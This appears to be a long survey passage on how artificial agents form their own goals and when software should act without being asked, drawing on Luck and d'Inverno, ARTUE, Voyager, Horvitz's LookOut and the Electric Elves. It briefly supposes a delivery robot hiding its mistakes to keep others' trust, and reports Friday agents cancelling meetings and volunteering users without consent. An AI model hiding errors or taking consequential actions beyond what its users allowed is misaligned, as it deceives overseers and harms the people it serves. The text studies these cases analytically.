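*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes a motivation by its kind, its strength, and whether that strength is fixed or variable. Hunger, for example, grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The paper adds a rule for destroying goals, under which the agent removes the goals whose removal best serves its motivations. The agent needs this rule because it should not generate a goal that is incompatible with those it already has.

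The tyre-fitting robot, with its motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation, shows how the two rules work together. Luck and d'Inverno give no numbers for it, so the ones here are invented. Achievement has a fixed strength of 6. Hunger starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each car the robot finishes, while self-preservation starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 as the motors warm up. The store holds three goals:

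- Recharging is worth the current strength of hunger.
- Pausing is worth the current strength of self-preservation.
- Fitting tyres is worth the strength of achievement minus half the strength of each of the other two, because the work drains the battery and heats the motors.

The charging point is away from the production line, so the robot can pursue only one of these goals at a time.

| Cars finished | Hunger | Self-preservation | Value of fitting tyres | Value of recharging | Value of pausing |
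|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 | 2.5 |

After two cars, fitting tyres is still worth more than recharging, so the robot keeps its goal. After the third car, recharging is worth 4 and fitting tyres 2.75, so switching to recharging gains 1.25. The robot drops the tyre goal, generates the goal of recharging and drives to the charging point. Once the battery is full and the motors have cooled, fitting tyres is worth 5 again, and the robot returns to the line.

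Luck and d'Inverno also mention simpler rules. A motivation might act only when its strength passes a threshold, or the strongest motivation might take control. With the same numbers, the strongest-motivation rule would keep the robot fitting tyres until hunger reached 7, after the sixth car. If the battery lasted only five cars, the robot would stop on the line. In the motivated agents that Timothy Norman and Derek Long designed in the mid-1990s, a possible goal reaches the planner only when the motive behind it passes a threshold, so the agent does not stop to plan for every brief need.

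The designer still supplies the motivations, the store of goals, the function that values goals, and the way the motivations' strengths change, which Luck and d'Inverno leave unspecified. The robot determines only when each goal becomes active and in what combination. It could not generate the goal of swapping batteries with the robot next to it unless somebody had put that goal in the store. The same limit applies to requests from others, because the agent adopts another's goal only if nothing in its store would serve its motivations better.

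Munroe and Luck (2004) later filled in some of the parts left open in *Agent Autonomy Through the 3M Motivational Taxonomy*. They sort motivations into three kinds, domain, social and constraint, and argue that these are enough for all the main aspects of an agent's activity. They also let the environment change a motivation's influence through "motivational cues", which are features that mark a situation as important. For the tyre robot, a warning light on the production line could be such a cue, raising self-preservation before the motors were hot.

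Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* also considers where to put an agent's motivations, using the example of a Mars rover whose changing drives generate goals while it plans and acts. The designer can keep the motivations in a separate component that passes goals to a planner, or build them into the planner's model of the world. This choice later led to a dispute about whether an agent needs a goal generator at all.

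### Goals that keep the agent working

Two of the tyre robot's three motivations concern the robot itself. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes this the whole source of proactive behaviour. The proposed architecture distinguishes between the World, which is everything outside the agent, and the Self, which is its hardware, software and knowledge. A reactive module plans responses to changes in the World. A proactive module checks continuously whether the agent's operating conditions hold. There are four types:

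- Survival conditions concern resources such as energy, memory and physical integrity.
- Safety and security conditions concern failures and attacks.
- Self-fulfilment conditions concern the agent's ability to learn and adapt.
- Social recognition conditions concern whether other agents accept and trust it.

When a condition fails, the proactive module produces what Sifakis calls a meta-goal, a set of goals any of which could restore the condition. If a self-driving car's battery falls below 15%, the set might contain recharging at station A, recharging at station B and returning to base. The module discards infeasible goals and chooses among the rest by comparing how useful they are and how well they fit the rules that apply to the car. It passes the chosen goal to the reactive module, which plans how to achieve it and carries out the plan.

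An agent can also form goals from a need for social recognition. In Sifakis's example, a delivery robot in a factory has faulty sensors and leaves several packages in the wrong places, so the other machines and the human supervisors stop relying on it. The robot detects the loss of trust and considers asking for a diagnostic check, offering to make test deliveries, or asking a person to verify its work. Such a robot might also find it useful to hide its mistakes. Sifakis's agents take norms into account but may violate one when another goal has priority, so the designer would have to rank honesty carefully against other goals.

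This definition of "proactive" is narrower than Wooldridge and Jennings's. A mail assistant that archives old messages because its storage is nearly full would be proactive. One that noticed two clashing appointments and offered to move one would be reacting to the World, even if its user saw the offer as initiative.

The architecture is a conceptual model, and Sifakis does not specify where the remedies come from. A designer can calculate them in advance or write them as rules, which gives the car a store of goals much like the tyre robot's. Machine learning could also supply them, and the agent might then find a remedy that its designer had not thought of, but the operating conditions would still come from the designer.

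### Goal-driven autonomy

A sudden storm may call for a new goal even when an agent's internal condition is perfect. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed a framework for agents that revise their goals when events surprise them. Their agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), commands a ship in a simulator that the US Navy uses for training officers. In one scenario it has to carry cargo, and a storm arrives on the way. It responds in four steps:

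1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The planner returns a plan together with the states that should follow each action. ARTUE compares these expectations with what it observes, and finds signs of a storm that it did not expect.
2. **Explain the discrepancy.** ARTUE looks for assumptions that would account for the observation, and concludes that a storm is approaching.
3. **Formulate a goal.** A rule links that situation to a goal, here that the ship should be in shelter, and gives the goal an intensity, which is a number for its importance.
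4. **Manage the goals.** ARTUE compares the new goal with those it already has. Shelter has the higher intensity, so it goes to the planner first, and delivering the cargo waits.

A BDI agent also revises its intentions when its beliefs change, but its basic loop has no separate step for explaining why events departed from the plan. The explanation matters because the same observation may call for different goals depending on its cause. A ship that has stopped moving may need a tow if its engine has failed, or protection if a submarine has hit it.

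Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on three scenarios, which McKenney and Ruml (2023) summarise in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*. In the first, a ship identifies nearby vessels until a submarine attacks unexpectedly. In the second, it carries cargo until lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises, after which it should seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunts a submarine while sweeping the mines the submarine lays.

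ARTUE performed well in tests against two simpler agents, one that planned only at the start and one that replanned whenever things went wrong but kept its original goal. Molineaux and colleagues concluded that each of ARTUE's components was necessary. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) extended the tests to a second simulation, a war game, and the agent that reasoned about its goals again did better than both alternatives. One would expect this result in scenarios where the original goal stops being the right one, because an agent that only replans would keep looking for better routes through the storm to deliver its cargo.

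ARTUE, however, relies on rules written by experts, called principles, that link situations to goals. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) point out in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* that ARTUE therefore cannot respond to a truly novel situation. Their extension, T-ARTUE, starts without principles and learns from an expert. It stores each surprise as a case, with its explanation and the goal the expert recommended, and is more likely to ask for help when a new situation resembles none of its cases.

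Each case contains between 40 and 70 facts, such as the position of every vessel, and only a few of them matter. When T-ARTUE has at least three cases with the same goal, it looks for facts they share and proposes a general rule, for instance that signs of a storm call for shelter. The expert confirms or rejects the rule. The expert can also criticise past decisions. If T-ARTUE has learned to resume its voyage after a storm and does so while a nearby ship is asking for help, the expert can say it should have helped the ship.

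Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on two of the scenarios, with a program playing the expert. They ran 30 trials on each scenario and repeated this 10 times. T-ARTUE reached 90% of the level that ARTUE achieved with its hand-written principles after 5 trials in the submarine hunt and after 15 in the iceberg scenario. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the hunt and 11.2 in the iceberg scenario. When the expert never criticised its decisions, it sometimes failed catastrophically, because nothing corrected a wrong generalisation it had made early on. T-ARTUE can therefore acquire goals that its programmers did not foresee, provided that the expert foresees them.

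### Does an agent need a separate goal generator?

McKenney and Ruml argue that a good planner makes machinery for generating goals unnecessary. Their agent has a single aim, to keep its total cost low. It is a warship on a 7-by-7 grid that protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. Moving costs 1. A hit on the warship costs 10 and its loss costs 40, while a hit on a cargo ship costs 20 and its loss costs 80.

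The agent uses hindsight optimization. Before each move, it generates 30 possible worlds that fit what it has seen, with the submarines in different places. For every available move, it plans five steps ahead in each world, then makes the move with the lowest average cost. McKenney and Ruml ran it in 200 random worlds for 30 steps, three times each. Its costs were lower than those of agents that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or went to whichever cargo ship was under attack. Only an agent that could see every submarine did better.

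The warship began to patrol without being given that goal, because moving guarded against more of the possible attacks it considered. It also behaved as though it had switched goals. In one run, it believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid unnecessary movement until two cargo ships came under attack. McKenney and Ruml dismiss the evidence that ARTUE did worse without its goal reasoning. They compare the test to removing an engine's carburettor, which stops that engine but does not show that every engine needs one.

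Their experiment shows that a planner can produce behaviour that looks like goal generation. They did not run ARTUE on their grid, and the rival agents resembled the simpler ones that ARTUE had beaten, so the experiment does not show that the planner would beat ARTUE. The planner also depended on knowledge from its designers, including a penalty for every kind of loss and a model of how submarines behave. The method still worked even though the submarines switched targets more readily than the model predicted.

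When something unforeseen happens, ARTUE fails if nobody has written a principle for the situation, while the planner fails if nobody has put the event into its model or attached a cost to it. But one cost can apply to many situations, so the planner's designer has to foresee what matters and how the world works, but doesn't have to decide in advance what the planner should do.

### Goals that arise from talking to someone

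A goal can also come from another agent. The simplest case is an order, which an obedient agent adopts unchanged. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, consider subtler exchanges. In one, Fred would like to watch a film or play cards, and Barney suggests watching a film or having tea in the garden. They end up going out, which neither had proposed. This would be strange behaviour in a servant, but it may be just what the designer of a companion or game character wants.

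De Giacomo and Lespérance borrow the Elementary Pragmatic Model from family therapy. In this model, four yes-or-no settings determine whether a person ends up accepting options proposed by both people, by that person alone, by the other person alone, and by neither. The sixteen possible combinations are called relational styles. The table shows what Fred wants after the conversation in seven of them.

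| Fred's relational style | What Fred now wants |
|---|---|
| Accepts only what both proposed | Film |
| Keeps to his own proposals | Film or cards |
| Takes over Barney's proposals | Film or tea |
| Accepts either person's proposals | Film, cards or tea |
| Rejects everything Barney proposed | Cards or going out |
| Accepts only what neither proposed | Going out |
| Accepts nothing | No goal |

They write this in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. The agent has goals in order of priority. Fred's goal of watching a film or playing cards serves a higher goal of doing something with Barney. After the conversation, Fred drops the old goal and adopts the new combination at the same priority, to serve the most specific higher goal that is compatible with what Barney proposed. A disagreement about tea therefore does not make Fred reconsider anything unrelated.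 They prove that the agent has the new goal after the exchange, and that it also intends to pursue the goal if this is consistent with its more important intentions.

Eight of the sixteen styles admit options that neither person proposed, and De Giacomo and Lespérance say that these yield goals that were unforeseen before the interaction. Fred and Barney may not have foreseen these goals, but the designer had listed all four activities. If the list were open-ended, "neither of those" would rule out only a few options, and the model does not explain how the agent would find another. The designer also has to supply the relational style. Studies of people suggest that everyone uses all sixteen styles, most often the one in which they keep to their own proposals and the one in which they accept only shared proposals. How an agent should choose its style for a given conversation remains open.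 The work consists of definitions and proofs, and De Giacomo and Lespérance leave testing its usefulness to future research.

### Learners that set their own goals

In all of these designs, the agent generates a goal because of a need, a surprise or a suggestion, but a child stacking blocks can set a goal without any of these. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys programs that set themselves goals in order to learn, which it calls autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Such an agent represents a goal as a description and a test of whether it has achieved the goal. It chooses a goal, tries to reach it, and uses the result to improve.

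The main difficulty is choosing goals that are worth practising. An agent that picks whatever is most novel may spend its life watching random noise, and one that picks whatever it does best learns nothing. A common answer is to follow learning progress, the change in the agent's own success rate. *CURIOUS*, a system that Colas, Fournier and colleagues presented in 2019, used it to train a simulated robot arm on several kinds of task. The rule has this form, where ε is a small share of practice that the agent divides equally among all N kinds of goal:

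learning progress = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

chance of practising a kind of goal = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × its learning progress ÷ total learning progress

Suppose that ε is 0.2, and that the arm has these invented success rates:

| Kind of goal | Earlier | Recent | Learning progress | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 98% | 98% | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 65% |
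| Stack two cubes | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The arm spends most of its time on pushing, where it is improving fastest, and little on what it has mastered or cannot do. Because the rule ignores whether a skill is improving or getting worse, the arm also practices skills it is losing. The designer supplies the kinds of goal and the tests of success, and the agent determines the order in which it learns the goals.

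The same group went further with *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), whose agent makes up goals from sentences. A simulated partner describes what the agent has just done, and the agent treats each description as a goal it could pursue again. It then swaps words that seem interchangeable to make sentences it has never heard. An agent that had learned to grow animals by bringing them food or water could set itself the goal of growing a plant. It might try food first and then discover that plants need water. Some of its sentences describe impossible things, such as growing a lamp, so it can waste effort, but it can also pursue goals that nobody specified in advance.

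Learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals, because the agent cannot attempt each one often enough to know its success rate. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven et al., 2025), the agent uses a language model to predict its success on a goal from that goal's similarity in meaning to others. In a text-based world with a large, changing set of goals, this was the only method tested that let the agent master the whole set.

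### Language models that propose their own tasks

A language model can propose goals because its training text describes a great many of them. Voyager (Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system that used this ability, played Minecraft using GPT-4. The model received the player's inventory, surroundings and record of past successes and failures, and a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. It proposed the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote code to carry it out. When the researchers replaced its proposals with a random sequence of tasks, the number of different items Voyager found fell by 93%. The proposals worked because GPT-4 had learned a good deal about Minecraft from its training text, so the goals that were new to Voyager were ones the game's players already knew.

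*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), turns task proposal itself into something the model learns. One model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model earns a reward for each puzzle it proposes according to how often it then solves it:

reward for proposing = 0 if it never solves the puzzle, otherwise 1 − its success rate

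The model earns a reward of 0.75 for writing a puzzle that it then solves in two attempts out of eight, and nothing for one that it solves every time. Like learning progress, this rule favours tasks at the edge of the model's ability. The training used no human-written problems, and it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics tests by 15.2 points. The model wrote the puzzles itself, in three formats that the designers supplied: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits some examples.

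The designers of both systems gave them a standing purpose. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) instead ran six models from four companies in a continuous loop with a memory and no task, for 18 runs in total. The agents fell into three patterns: they carried out projects over many cycles, ran experiments on their own thought processes, or wrote at length about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run. A language model without a task will therefore propose one, but its proposal probably depends heavily on its training. Running the agents in a loop also came close to an instruction, because they had to infer from it that they should do something.

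### A robot on an island

In *la VIDA*, Addison describes a case that shows how far each mechanism can go beyond what its designer foresaw. Alfred, a household robot, is separated from its family on a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island. It has a full battery and works perfectly, but there are no floors to vacuum or clothes to wash, so none of its goals makes sense any more.

Addison's solution combines motivations with goal reasoning. Alfred has a personality, values, and drives that follow from its roles. A housekeeper, for example, has a drive to maintain order. The system discards goals whose preconditions fail, such as cooking when there is no food, and chooses among the rest by balancing usefulness against fit with Alfred's motivations. In experiments, the version with motivations achieved more useful goals on average than the version without. But Addison wrote the library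 of goals and most of the figures that describe them by hand, so Alfred can do only what someone thought of beforehand.

| Mechanism | What it could do for Alfred | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations and a store | Make a stored goal active at a new time | The store |
| Self-maintenance | Look for power when the battery runs low | The listed conditions and known remedies |
| Goal-driven autonomy | Notice that the family is gone and look for a cause | The principles, or the expert's advice |
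| A planner with costs | Find an unplanned way to avoid a known loss | The costs and the model of the world |
| Interaction | Combine its wishes with those of anyone it met | The list of possible activities |
| Curiosity | Practise whatever it is learning fastest | The space of goals, which language can extend |
| A language model | Propose building a shelter or a signal fire | What the model learned in training, and whether it can tell if it has succeeded |

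The language model can propose by far the widest range of goals, because nobody has to have linked islands with signal fires for this particular robot. But a proposed goal also needs a test of success, and the systems with good results got their tests from outside sources. Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter, and the robot arm used a simulator that reported where the cubes were. Alfred could light a fire and see that it burned, but it could not easily tell whether lighting a fire was a sensible goal.

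Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) argue in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* that any agent in an open world will meet events outside its past learning, sometimes without the knowledge or time to weigh its options. If the tide is coming in, for example, a stored goal of staying dry may serve an agent better than a long list of new ideas.

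## When should an agent act without being asked?

An agent that can generate its own goals can usually find something to do. If it works for somebody, though, help that nobody asked for can be a nuisance or do damage. Suppose the mail assistant notices that the employee has two appointments at ten o'clock on Tuesday. It could move one, offer to move one, or leave them alone. The best choice depends on how likely the employee is to want the change, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the assistant is allowed to make the change.

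### What counts as initiative

Wooldridge and Jennings require every agent to take the initiative, and Wooldridge's lecture slides add "recognising opportunities" to this requirement. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) treat being "self-starting" as part of autonomy. A user has to start a standard program directly, but a self-starting agent "can sense changes to its environment and decide when to act".

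Self-starting is a weaker requirement than recognising an opportunity. A thermostat senses a change and acts on it without anyone starting it, but it only responds. An event is an opportunity only in relation to a goal. If a meeting room becomes free on Thursday, that matters only to an assistant that still has a meeting to place. An event can therefore prompt initiative, provided that the agent works out from its goals what to do in response.

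An agent may act unasked in three ways:

- It takes unrequested steps toward a requested goal. The employee asks for a meeting on Thursday, and the assistant also books a projector.
- It anticipates a wish. The evening before a client's visit, the assistant collects the client's recent messages, although nobody has mentioned them.
- It pursues a goal that nobody requested, such as improving the firm's relations with its competitors.

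Etzioni and Weld's agent, the Internet Softbot, mostly took unrequested steps. A user could ask it for all of a researcher's technical reports that were not already on the local computer. The Softbot found the researcher's machine, looked up which reports were there, and checked which ones the user already had before planning the downloads. The user had not asked for these steps, but few users would object to them, because the Softbot could not have fulfilled the request without them.

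The same action can fall under any of the three headings, depending on the reason for it. Moving one of Tuesday's appointments serves a requested goal if the employee has told the assistant to prevent clashes. It is anticipation if the employee has never mentioned clashes but would want them prevented. If the assistant moves the appointment to make time for its own software update, it is pursuing a goal of its own, as the tyre robot does when it recharges.

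### The dispute over whether software should take the initiative

In the 1990s some researchers thought interfaces should leave the initiative with the user. One of them, Ben Shneiderman, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act on them in quick, reversible steps, and see the results at once. Pattie Maes wanted software to do more by itself. They debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

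Shneiderman argued that people who can see and predict what a system does feel in control, and are therefore willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. A press release for the CHI 97 conference summarised his position as saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman also thought that designers underused human eyesight. One of his laboratory's displays showed 4,700 young offenders as points, placed by age and by the number of days they had waited for a treatment plan. Some unexpected lines of points turned out to be groups the police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anybody could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that an eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

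Maes replied that direct manipulation suited a kind of computing that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, a typical computer had one expert user, and every file was where that user had put it. By 1997 computers gave access to a network that changed constantly and had no overall structure, and many users could not program a video recorder. Maes argued that people with too much to keep track of have to delegate, as busy professionals do to students and assistants. Her examples included Letizia, an agent that Henry Lieberman had built to watch a person browse the Web, extract common keywords from the pages visited, and look ahead through the links for related pages.

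Etzioni and Weld had already made a similar case, writing that clicking and dragging works well for printing a file but does not scale to searching massive networks. They suggested direct manipulation for tasks people enjoy and delegation for tedious ones. They also warned that badly designed guides to the Web behave like "backseat drivers", constantly making annoying suggestions.

An incident at the second debate supports Shneiderman's point about control. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat used it to photograph the event, and most of his pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for poor instructions, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. The camera acted only when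 somebody pressed the button, so it showed no initiative. If people can misjudge automation that they start themselves, they will probably find it even harder to supervise software that acts without being asked.

The two sides were partly discussing different tasks. Shneiderman's examples were collections that fit on a screen, while Maes's main example was the Web, which does not. Neither side's examples cover the many tasks that people could easily do by hand but would sometimes like to find already done, such as entering an appointment in a calendar.

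### Horvitz's rule

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used this task to show that the two approaches could work together. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he starts from the fact that a program is usually uncertain about what its user wants. He argues that the program should act only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing.

Let G be a goal that the user may have, such as making an appointment from the message on the screen, and let p be the probability that the user has it, given the evidence. A stands for acting, and ¬ means "not". There are four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The figures here are invented:

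| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| The agent does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

Leaving alone a user who wants no help is as good as giving help that is wanted. Failing to give wanted help is worth 0.4, because the user can still make the appointment by hand. Opening an unwanted calendar window that covers the user's work is worth only 0.2.

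The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

As p rises from 0 to 1, the first quantity climbs in a straight line and the second falls in one. They are equal at a threshold, p*, and the agent should act only above it. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting the terms in p gives

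p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is what the user gains from wanted help, and the bracket on the right is what the user loses from unwanted help. Solving for p* gives

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] ÷ ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

or, more simply, loss ÷ (loss + gain). With these figures the loss is 0.8 and the gain is 0.6, so p* is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. The agent should open the calendar if it is at least 57% sure that the user wants an appointment.

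The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If an unwanted action does 20 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is about 5%. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) gives an example of the second case, a hypothetical system that listens to pilots and air-traffic controllers and warns them when they seem to have misunderstood one another. Such a misunderstanding led to the Tenerife crash of 1977, which killed 583 people. A needless warning does far less harm, so even a small chance of a misunderstanding would justify one, unless false alarms became so common that crews stopped listening.

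The threshold also moves with the user's circumstances. Horvitz describes three such changes, and the numbers below continue the invented example:

| Circumstance | Change in utility | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The user is deep in another task | u(A,¬G) falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.63 |
| The user has a large screen, so an extra window hides less | u(A,¬G) rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 |
| The user is in a hurry | u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.47 |

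### Asking first

The agent can also ask the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than a wanted action that simply happens. Suppose that asking is worth 0.85 if the user has the goal and 0.7 if not. The three expected utilities are then:

- doing nothing: 0.4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p
- asking: 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.15p
- acting: 1p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

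Asking becomes better than doing nothing at p = 0.40, where 0.7 + 0.15p = 1 − 0.6p. Acting becomes better than asking at about p = 0.77, where 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.15p. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.57, and the agent should ask when p is between them.

| Probability that the user has the goal | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.36 | Do nothing |
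| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.68 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Act |

If the user is so busy that a question is worth 0.15 less in either case, asking is never the best choice, whatever the probability, so the agent should go back to the single threshold.

The rule is only as good as the utilities someone supplies and the agent's estimate of p. Because p is the probability that the user has a certain goal, the rule can guide an agent that anticipates a wish or considers an extra step toward a request, but not one that pursues a goal of its own.

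### LookOut and its mistakes

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that adds scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that the user will want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It uses a support vector machine, a method that learns to separate two classes of examples. Horvitz initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut does nothing, asks the user, or works out a date and time from the message and fills in an appointment for the user to check. Users can change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves, and LookOut can keep learning from how they handle their mail.

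Timing also matters, since an offer that appears before the user has finished reading is a distraction. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at messages before they called up the scheduling service. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waits longer before making an offer about a longer message.

LookOut will sometimes guess wrong, and much of its design makes wrong guesses cheap:

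- If it fails to offer help, the user can click an icon that is always on the screen.
- If it asks at a bad moment and gets no answer, it makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It waits longer when it is more confident that the user wants help, or when it hears the user say "hmmm".
- If it cannot tell which day a message refers to, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user.
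- If it picks the wrong time, the user is usually already near the right place in the calendar and can correct the entry.

These features limit annoyance and also move the thresholds. The icon makes a missed chance to help less harmful, which raises the threshold and lets LookOut hold back more often. The apologetic exit lowers the threshold for asking, and calendar entries that are easy to correct lower the threshold for acting. A program whose mistakes are easy to correct may act on a weaker guess than one whose mistakes are hard to undo. Horvitz reports no figures on how often LookOut guessed correctly or how much time it saved, so LookOut shows how the rule can work in a program but not that users were better off.

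### The Electric Elves

Horvitz's rule treats a question as a single act with a fixed value, but a user may not reply, and other people may be waiting. Researchers at the University of Southern California met this problem in Electric Elves, a set of agents that helped their own research group with its daily routine. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system. Adjustable autonomy means that the right to make a decision can move between agent and person while the system runs.

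Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch, and track the user's location through a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. Its hardest task was predicting whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually predict this better, but Friday could not keep interrupting to ask.

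In the first version, each Friday learned from its user by building decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no rules. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. One tree learned what to do, and another learned whether to ask. Early tests went well. Then Friday began to wait indefinitely for users who did not answer, while their colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit, after which Friday made the decision itself if the user had not replied within five minutes. With the agents running all day and night, four serious mistakes followed:

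- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, because the time limit forced it to choose and it chose badly.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everybody else.
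- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, after it had again over-generalised and the time limit had run out.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that handing over control only once was too rigid. Waiting for the user wasted other people's time, and handing the decision back to an agent that could not make it well led to serious mistakes. They instead used a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. The agent Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply came, ask again, and decide alone only as a last resort.

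The value of a decision made at a given moment is the expected quality of the decision minus the cost of having waited until then. To value a whole strategy, Friday averages over the moments at which the user might reply. In the simplest case, Friday asks and then acts alone at a deadline:

value = chance of a reply × (quality of the user's decision − cost of waiting for it) + chance of no reply × (quality of Friday's decision − cost of waiting until the deadline)

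Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4. The user replies within five minutes 60% of the time, and waiting for the reply reduces the value by 1 on average. If no reply comes in five minutes, Friday decides, and the delay reduces the value by 2. Asking first is then worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, compared with 4 for acting at once. If the user is out of the office and replies only 5% of the time, asking is worth about 2.4, so Friday should act at once.

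Suppose that Friday's own decision is risky, such as cancelling a meeting with the director, and is worth −20. Asking, then acting if no reply comes, is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−22) = −3.4. If a postponement costs 1 and raises the chance of a reply to 90%, with the waiting costs unchanged, the value rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−23) = 4.9. These figures are invented, but they show why a short delay can be better than deciding at once or acting after a time limit.

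Scerri and colleagues calculated such values for different meetings, using their own estimates of how quickly users reply and how fast the cost of waiting grows:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
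| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The negative numbers are enormous because the model makes the penalty for waiting grow exponentially, so they aren't literal estimates. Comparing the other columns is more informative. No strategy is best in every row, which is why a fixed time limit caused trouble.

The new Friday used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy in each situation. This model lists the possible situations, the available actions, and the probability and reward of each result, and a standard algorithm uses it to compute the best action in every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. It heavily penalized wrongful cancellations, so Friday asked before it cancelled anything important. It also penalized each postponement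 and ruled out a fourth, so Friday would choose one long delay over many short ones.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings rescheduled, and Friday made at least half of those changes without asking. Over seven months, agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and in five of the seven auctions an agent made the final choice. People decided the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. After the change of method, the agents never repeated the four serious mistakes, and the remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

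This evidence comes from researchers who judged their own system in their own group and chose the costs their model relied on. The comparison between the two methods is still persuasive because the same people had lived with both. The researchers also noted that users felt they had less privacy with their locations on a web page, and that some changed their own habits to suit Friday, although it was meant to adapt to them. These users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

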